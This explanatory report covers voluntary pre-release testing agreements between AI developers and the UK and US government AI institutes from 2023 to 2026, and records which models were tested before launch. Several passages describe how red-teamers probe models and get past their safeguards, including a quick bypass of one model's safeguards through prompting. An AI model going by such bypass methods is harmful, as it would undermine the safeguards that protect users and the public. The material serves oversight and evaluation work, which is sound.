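# Pre-release testing agreements between AI companies and the UK and US government institutes, 2023 to 2026

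## How governments came to test AI models before release

Under a pre-release testing agreement, an AI company lets a government body examine a new model before customers or the public can use it. Britain and the United States each announced a body for this work in November 2023, and leading American companies began giving them access during 2024. No law obliged the companies to do so, so anyone judging such an agreement has to ask whether it can constrain a company against its wishes or lasts only as long as it suits the company.

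### Frontier models and how to test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In 2023, when governments took up the subject, the obvious examples were the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Which models qualify changes as stronger ones are released, and companies have used different definitions. The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A later pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also covered models that only match the most advanced ones (AGORA is an online archive of AI policy documents).

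Pre-release testing is the testing of an AI model by an outside body before the developer offers it to customers or the public. Official documents usually call this "pre-deployment testing" and call the tests "evaluations". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, and adds that they are not pass-or-fail exams.

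The UK's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) described its testing techniques in February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Testers put large sets of questions to a model and compare its answers with those of other models. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model and try to break its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Other studies compare what people can do with the model's help with what they can do using existing tools such as internet search. Finally, testers give the model software tools and a goal and watch how far it gets without a human. At that stage, the tests covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of the safeguards.

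Testing a model before release matters because the company can still retrain it, add safeguards or hold it back, and nobody outside has yet had the chance to misuse it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies. However, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that a model can gain abilities after release, for instance when the developer connects it to web search or when outsiders find a better way of prompting it, and calls for tests at intervals throughout a model's life.

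### Why governments wanted to test for themselves

Until then, companies had judged their own products. "That must change", Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the Bletchley Park summit (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The UK government objected that most evaluations of the strongest systems took place inside the leading companies, that there was no common standard of quality, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Even an honest company has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably when it has a launch date and competitors.

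National security was another reason for governments to test models. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. British ministers concluded that only governments could run such evaluations. They also wanted to learn about AI, because they thought they could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand. They gave their new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

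Early evidence partly supported the worry. UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Working with the company Faculty AI, its researchers also bypassed one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and within a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. But answering written questions well does not establish competence in a laboratory. The researchers noted that models were often wrong and might even set a novice back, and that the cyber findings relied on expert judgement, with no comparison group of people working unaided. The results supported close monitoring but did not show that any model then on sale was too dangerous to sell.

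UK AISI considered the science of testing AI models too young for anyone to certify with confidence that a particular system was safe. An outside test could verify a company's claims and find weaknesses the company had missed. If it found none, that meant only that the testers had not found any with the methods and time they had.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out partly by independent experts. In the full text from the White House, the companies agreed to red-team every major new model within scope for biological,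 chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the ability to control physical systems, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. They also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations.

None of this gave a government access to an unreleased model. The companies could choose the outside testers, who were to be "independent domain experts". In a separate commitment on sharing information, the companies promised to "work toward" exchanges about dangerous capabilities and to engage with governments "as appropriate". The companies meant their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

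Britain had sought access more directly. In April 2023 Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in the following months Sunak reported that the leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The American companies had promised the White House independent testing of their models, but their pledge to Britain would let a foreign government examine the models itself.

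### What the companies and governments promised at Bletchley Park

The first international AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, all the countries present, including China, signed a general declaration on risk. A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what that session agreed, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, but not China. The companies in the group were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

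The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. They agreed that models should be tested both before and after release. The rest of the wording was less firm. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing capability. They would share results with other countries where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. No company committed to provide a particular model, to do so a set number of days before launch, or to wait for the result. The participants agreed no penalty for companies that did not take part.

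Britain was also at a particular disadvantage because most of the companies in the room were American. Governments recognised an increasing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", so on a plain reading that job fell mainly to the US government. Britain could rely on a reservation preserving governments' right to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, but it did not promise access to the models.

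British officials described the outcome in stronger terms than the participants had used. The UK government wrote on its cover page for the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that the participants had "agreed to collaborate" on testing. In a press release, it announced that responsibility for determining safety would no longer be left "solely with the companies". Sunak went furthest in his speech, where he spoke of a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release and thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The companies may well have said as much in private, but they put their names to much less in public. A reader who knows the event only from the speech will expect more of the later agreements than anyone had promised.

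### Two institutes without legal powers

Both governments used the summit to launch permanent testing bodies. The US announced its institute on 1 November, according to *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. The US AI Safety Institute would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The US Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would develop standards for testing AI models, provide testing environments for researchers and work with its British counterpart.

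Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute the next day by converting the research side of the Taskforce. The institute kept the Taskforce's researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth, and the government promised to continue its annual funding to the end of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money. The companies' pledge of access did not automatically carry over to the institute, and ministers wrote that they "will seek" the same access for it.

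Neither government gave its institute legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The UK government wrote from the start that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three months later, UK AISI described its work as "a secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight. The US institute has also always depended on companies' consent. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists "voluntary agreements" as the way it works with developers.

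There were good reasons to start this way. The science was young, and the British institute had only about two dozen researchers in February 2024. It could not test every new model, so it chose among them by estimating their risk from factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to make the model available. The institute would have struggled to defend a decision to block a product. But this is a weaker argument against giving testers a right to examine models, since they can do so before the science is mature and may need to examine many models before it can mature.

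### The partnership and the Seoul commitments

On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments, according to the US Department of Commerce. Such a memorandum states what the parties intend to do, and courts normally cannot enforce it. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists the intentions: a shared approach to evaluations, joint research, possible staff exchanges, and at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The institutes also meant to share information, subject to national laws and to "contracts", which leaves room for any confidentiality terms a company has negotiated.

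The two institutes used the partnership almost at once. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute had tested the model and passed the results to its US counterpart under the memorandum, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

The companies made their next promises at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen signed, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai, and others joined later. According to the text held by AGORA, each company undertook to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. This promise was much firmer than any made at Bletchley because it tied release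 decisions to test results.

Each company, however, would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and would assess for itself whether a model had crossed them. These assessments "should consider" results from government evaluators, again as appropriate. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that they do not. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the British institute had no claim of its own on a Californian developer unless the US government named it as an appropriate evaluator. In an update before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still described what it had signed at Bletchley and Seoul as "voluntary commitments".

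### The names of the two institutes

Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a UK AISI note. The American one has been renamed twice. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the first change on 3 June 2025, MeriTalk reported. The second came in 2026. By late September, President Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the institute's new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "The UK institute" and "the US institute" refer to these two bodies, whatever their names at the time.

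| Body | Official name | From |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| The US institute | US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 (announced) |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2026 (in use by 12 October) |

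## What the agreements promise and how to judge them

The US institute signed its first access agreements ten months after the Biden administration announced the institute's creation. Access agreements can cover testing both before and after release, and most signed so far are memoranda of understanding. The British government has published several of its agreements in full, while the US government has described its own only in press releases and officials' remarks.

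### The August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI

The US institute announced a memorandum with each company on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes both as a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate models and reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

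This went well beyond the Bletchley statement, in which no company committed to provide a particular model. But a framework for receiving access is less binding than a duty to provide it, and NIST did not say whether a company may decline to give access. The parties may still have to agree, for each model, on which version the testers get, for how long and under what security.

Which models the agreements cover also depends on the word "major", which NIST did not define. Developers release flagship models, smaller and cheaper versions, and updates under the same name. An update that a company considers minor could still make a model much better at hacking. It is also unclear whether the memoranda cover a model that a company uses internally for months and never sells, since NIST described access in relation to public release.

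NIST also did not say how long before release the institute would get a model, so either two days or two months with it would count as access before release. It did not say whether the institute could publish its findings without the company's consent, or how either party could end the arrangement.

The memoranda's name is the best evidence that they are not binding. Such documents can still contain binding clauses, usually on confidentiality, and nobody can rule that out without the text. At the time, TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. The bill, which Newsom later vetoed, would have penalized companies that broke it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at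 the national level".

The memoranda were also politically vulnerable. NIST presented the tests as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Britain's agreements with individual companies

Britain had been getting promises of access from AI companies since 2023, but it did not publish agreements setting them out at the time. From 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, signed and published memoranda with AI companies. These deal mostly with economic cooperation, such as the use of AI in public services, data centres and research talent. All are expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Of the four with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only the Google DeepMind memorandum gives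 the institute access to models.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest of the four agreements, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. Under it, the parties agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute, but it does not mention access to models for testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is weaker still, saying that cooperation with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) does promise access to the Canadian developer's latest models, but only for researchers on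 two government fellowship schemes. Cohere's work with the institute "may include exploring research collaborations".

Anthropic and OpenAI give the British institute early access to their models, but on terms that outsiders cannot read. Both memoranda refer to existing partnerships with the institute, which had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight months before Kyle and Amodei signed Anthropic's memorandum. Both are also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so there may be contracts, for instance on confidentiality, that neither side has published.

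Google DeepMind makes the firmest commitment on access in any of the four. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". But this commitment appears in a sentence about joint research, and the parties do not say that access will come before release. "Priority" does not necessarily mean before release, because they also promise British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, including its WeatherNext forecasting models. They do not define a frontier model or say how soon the institute will get access to one.

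The Google DeepMind memorandum is the only one of the four with a fixed term. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, or until about the end of 2028. It has no procedure for leaving early, but nothing in it is binding, so either side could stop cooperating.

Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum with the institute on the same day. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas" among its terms. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to shared "access to data and ideas" but does not mention models. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but there is no published text to check. The planned research covers subjects such as the monitoring of models' written reasoning and AI's effects on the economy, which are only loosely related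 to deciding whether a particular model is ready for launch. Isaac and Larter also write that the company has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023, so testing began two years before either memorandum existed.

A signed memorandum can also lead to little of the work it describes. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (March 2026) reported that the government, in reply to a freedom of information request, confirmed that DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI memorandum. The reply concerned trials of AI in public services and doesn't show how many OpenAI models the institute had tested. But the memorandum gave neither party a way to require the work.

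### The renegotiated memoranda and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

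Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the old agreements or the new ones, so the best available way to see what changed is to compare NIST's two press releases. In 2024 the agency emphasised safety research, safety improvements and work with the British institute. In 2026 it emphasised national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, and it did not mention the British institute. The comparison shows that the US government changed what it wanted from testing, or at least how it presented it, but not that any company's obligations became lighter or heavier.

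The 2026 release does give more detail about the tests. Developers "frequently" provide models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, though NIST did not write that they must. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. All this should help testers find dangerous capabilities, although the 2024 memoranda may have allowed these practices too.

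NIST also reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include assessments made after release, so it cannot be used to work out how often companies handed over a model early. The agency added that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That flexibility could let testers request new kinds of access without renegotiating, but depending on the wording, it could also let a company offer less.

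Microsoft announced its American agreement together with a British one. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work to test the company's frontier models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, or red-teaming, with the US institute. With the British institute, it will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. The British institute's short notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, covers the same research but does not mention access before release. NIST stated that its own agreement with Microsoft provides for such access.

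### Known and unknown terms

The table shows what is publicly known about each agreement. "Unknown" means the parties have not disclosed such a term, though one may exist.

| Agreement | Full text public? | Legally binding? | Access to models | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | No | Probably not; exact terms unknown | "Major new models", before and after release | Unknown; since renegotiated |
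| The same two memoranda, as renegotiated by May 2026 | No | Probably not; exact terms unknown | Before and after release | Unknown |
| US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | No | Probably not; exact terms unknown | Before and after release | Unknown |
| DSIT with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | No | No mention | No end date |
| DSIT with Cohere, June 2025 | Yes | No | For research fellows only | No end date |
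| DSIT with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | No | No mention | No end date |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | No | "Priority technical access"; no mention of timing | After 36 months |
| UK institute with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | No | Unknown | For research, according to the company | Unknown |
| UK institute with Microsoft, May 2026 | No | Unknown | Joint testing, according to the company; timing unknown | Unknown |

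The table has no columns for three terms because every row would have the same entry. No party has disclosed a definition of a "major" or "frontier" model, a minimum period of notice before release, or a rule on whether an institute may publish over a company's objection. The four DSIT memoranda contain no such terms, though the other agreements may. Google DeepMind and the British institute plan joint publications, but that plan doesn't settle what happens when they disagree about a finding.

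There are good reasons to keep some details of testing secret, and the parties may have agreed to confidentiality before anyone thought of publishing. But publishing a notice period would not help anyone build a weapon, and it would reveal little about a company's products. The British government publishes its DSIT memoranda with companies, which suggests that companies will accept publication, at least when the documents commit them to so little.

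### Five tests for an access agreement

An agreement should be judged by how the parties behave as well as by its wording, because a loosely worded agreement can work well for years if both sides want it to, and a strict one can fail because nobody enforces it. The aim is to establish whether the agreement binds a company even when it would rather not comply, or whether the company is only cooperating by choice.

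| Test | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Can a party withhold or block access at no cost? | A company launches a major model without offering it for testing, or a government stops a handover, and neither suffers for it |
| Access | Is access early and deep enough to find problems? | Testers get the model only days before launch, or get only the version that customers will use |
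| Consequence | Can a finding change the model or its release? | The institute reports a serious problem and the company launches the same model on the same date |
| Disclosure | Can outsiders learn whether a test took place and what it found? | The public hears of a test only if the company or the government chooses to mention it |
| Survival | Does the arrangement outlast a change of government, leadership or commercial interest? | Access stops or shrinks after an election, a new appointment or a commercial dispute |

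None of the published British memoranda penalizes a company for refusing to cooperate. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, the parties agree that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. This keeps procurement fair, but it means the government cannot use contracts to reward cooperation.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with, so a company that stays away loses access to that expertise. It may also fear bad publicity or stricter laws. These incentives are probably weakest when a company is in a hurry to launch a model that it expects to do badly in tests, which is when testing matters most. A company can also decline to sign an agreement at all. Meta and Amazon joined the White House commitments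 of 2023, but neither was among the five companies in NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

Governments can also block access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Neither company's published memorandum with Britain gave ministers any remedy. An agreement between a government and a foreign company therefore has to pass the refusal test twice, once for the company and once for its home government.

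The access test covers how much time testers get and how deeply they can examine the model. Testers need time to run their experiments, and the company then needs time to act on the results before launch. Depth matters because a refusal doesn't show whether a model is unable to help with a dangerous request or is able to help but trained to decline. Testers can distinguish the two with a safeguard-reduced version, a copy of the model with some safeguards removed. They also need the ordinary version to find out how easily a user could get past its safeguards. A few days of testing may be enough for a small update to a model the testers already know, but would be hard to defend for a new flagship model.

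It is harder to assess what effect the testing had, because under these agreements a finding mattered only if the company acted on it. Companies have sometimes done so. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described "concrete security improvements" following research and evaluations by the US institute in partnership with the British one. Such fixes make a product safer even when they are voluntary. But a company has its own reasons to fix a security flaw, especially if the fix is easy, and it might have found the same flaw later without help. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a launch, or giving up a profitable feature, because of what government testers had found.

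Outsiders can seldom apply these tests without disclosure. In January 2026 the British government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their most recent frontier models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The question concerned models already on the market. A yes or no would have revealed nothing about unreleased products or how to get a model's help with a weapon, both of which are reasonable to keep secret.

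The US government has been at least as reluctant to disclose the voluntary framework for pre-release review that it drew up under a June 2026 executive order. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), by the group's counsel, states that the White House declined in August to disclose the framework's contents, participants or legal basis, while reportedly acknowledging that it was not classified.

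Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Among its legal grounds for withholding that document, the government cited Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier acknowledgement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal also came despite an agreement with the non-profit in September. The lawsuit does not cover the companies' own memoranda, but anyone who requests those will probably meet resistance.

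The American memoranda outlasted both the presidency under which they were signed and the executive order that NIST said they built on. It is unclear how much of their content survived, because the parties rewrote the terms and published neither version. An institute can also change while its agreements stay in force. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US institute were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence. A company that agreed to share models with a technical agency may then be dealing with the president's advisers.

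Britain's arrangements depend on politics in both Britain and the United States. The Google DeepMind memorandum will expire before the 2029 deadline for the next British general election, so it will need to be renewed even if the government does not change. Britain's access to American models depends on the US government's consent. After the British institute regained early access in October 2026, Narayan said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", Stan reported.

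## Which models were handed over, and when

Outsiders can judge whether an access agreement works by checking whether the institute had each model before the company released it. The British government declines to list the models its institute had, and the US government has given only a total, so outsiders have to build the record from company announcements, the institutes' posts, answers in Parliament and press reports.

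### How to check a single release

Showing that an institute received a model before release requires the release date and a statement that the institute had the model before then. The release date is the first day on which customers or the public could use the model, whatever the company called that version. A company's statement that an institute has tested the model is not enough, because both institutes also test models after release. The version matters too, since developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch.

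The best evidence is a statement by an institute that names the model and gives the timing. A system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks, is nearly as good. Companies normally publish the card on release day and sometimes revise it later, so a government test it describes probably happened before launch. But some models are released without a card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Press reports based on unnamed officials can fill gaps, but readers cannot check them.

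Handing over a model for testing did not require giving the government a copy of it. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 to let his government test their models before release, but nobody had settled the technical details. British officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have given them complete copies. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

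Under the compromise that followed, the testers connected to models running on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. In these early cases, "handing over" a model meant giving the institute a connection to it, which the company could presumably switch off.

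### The complaints of spring 2024

In February 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before release. By May it had reported running its tests "on a frontier model before it was deployed", without naming the model, and seeing "real engagement" from the leading companies.

The institute published its first results the same month. They covered five models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). It would not say which companies had made them (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). All five were already available to the public, so the tests are not evidence that the institute had early access to models.

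Politico had reported that some developers had not let the institute test their unreleased models. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that this, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked the government to name every model the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and state whether the developer had made changes or declined to make them. It also asked for a list of the models the institute had failed to get, with the reasons, and the name of any developer that had refused. Computer Weekly asked the institute's parent department whether the institute had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, and received no response.

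Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that, as of 21 June 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most companies in the Bletchley testing group, including OpenAI and Meta, had apparently not provided any.

Some of the others may not have refused. They may have had no new frontier model to offer in those seven months, or the institute, which was still hiring, may not have asked for every model. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, if Hersey's information was right, did not give it to the institute first.

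Whether that broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. The MPs wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley, but no company had committed there to provide a particular model. OpenAI's earlier pledge at Downing Street is a better basis for the complaint. However, Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, and a company could argue that it had kept its word by giving the institute priority access to a model already on sale. The complaint is weaker against Meta, which was not among the three companies that TIME reported were at the Downing Street meeting.

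### The first confirmed handovers

The first well-documented case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched in June 2024. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it had recently provided the model to the UK institute for "pre-deployment safety evaluation". Hersey called this disclosure a rare move for a company.

The announcement establishes which model was tested, which institute tested it, and that the testing was over by launch day. Anthropic did not have to publish this, and a month earlier the institute had refused to name the companies whose models it had tested. But the announcement is still Anthropic's account of its own good conduct. The US institute received the British results, but that does not mean it received the model.

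The evidence for the next two cases is stronger because both institutes confirmed them. The institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. According to NIST, the testers had "a limited period of pre-deployment access" and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and published an account on 18 December 2024, shortly after the model's release. For a few months, the agreements worked much as officials had described them, with both governments testing models before release and a public report following within weeks.

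By then OpenAI was also cooperating with the UK institute. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the 16 included an OpenAI model.

TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Three people with knowledge of the matter said the third was Google's Gemini Ultra, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. Gemini Ultra was released to the public in February 2024, so it could be the unnamed model the institute mentioned that May, but neither Google nor the institute had announced the test.

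### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was experimental. She said that Google had already run its own safety tests and would publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, when the model went into production. TIME noted that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

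*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, covers the following weeks. On 9 April Google did not answer direct questions from Fortune about whether the UK institute had taken part in testing. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a short model card that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had been involved, but did not name them. PauseAI also found no names in the technical reports Google published up to June.

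On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked the company to accept that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outside parties that tested each model, with exact dates.

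Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson told TIME and Fortune that "as part of our development process" its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March, although most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release. The outside testers Google named were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

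Both of Google's statements can be true. If development continues until the production launch, a test in April or May is part of the development process, and Google could even have called it "pre-deployment". The parliamentarians' definition is better for judging access, because people can misuse a model as soon as it is available, whatever the company calls it.

The parliamentarians were right about disclosure. In Seoul the companies had agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments take part in assessing their models. The agreement set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had complied by answering a magazine's question in August. But Google had not answered the same question in April, when the answer would have told users of a new model that the British government had not tested it before release.

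Their case on testing was weaker. Google had not promised in Seoul to give a government every model before release, and it said it had done its own tests. PauseAI itself accused the company of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before release.

Other companies had also published little. TIME reported that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI had published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days late. Nolan described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had picked Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

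### Gemini 3 and the question in Parliament

Google handled its next flagship model, Gemini 3, differently. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the leaders of Google DeepMind announced the model on 18 November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The DeepMind leaders wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors. The announcement came less than three months after the letter. The criticism may have influenced the handover, but Google could have planned it anyway.

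The announcement met part of the parliamentarians' third demand by naming the institute on launch day, but it did not give the test's dates or results. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers worked on "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google compared the two versions itself and found no material change in capability. Testing an earlier version is reasonable, because testing takes time and a company can't stop changing a product for months, but the outside results apply to the released model only if Google's comparison was sound.

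Gemini 3 prompted a parliamentary question in January 2026 about early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan, the AI minister, declined to comment on any of the four companies, so the answer does not show which had cooperated.

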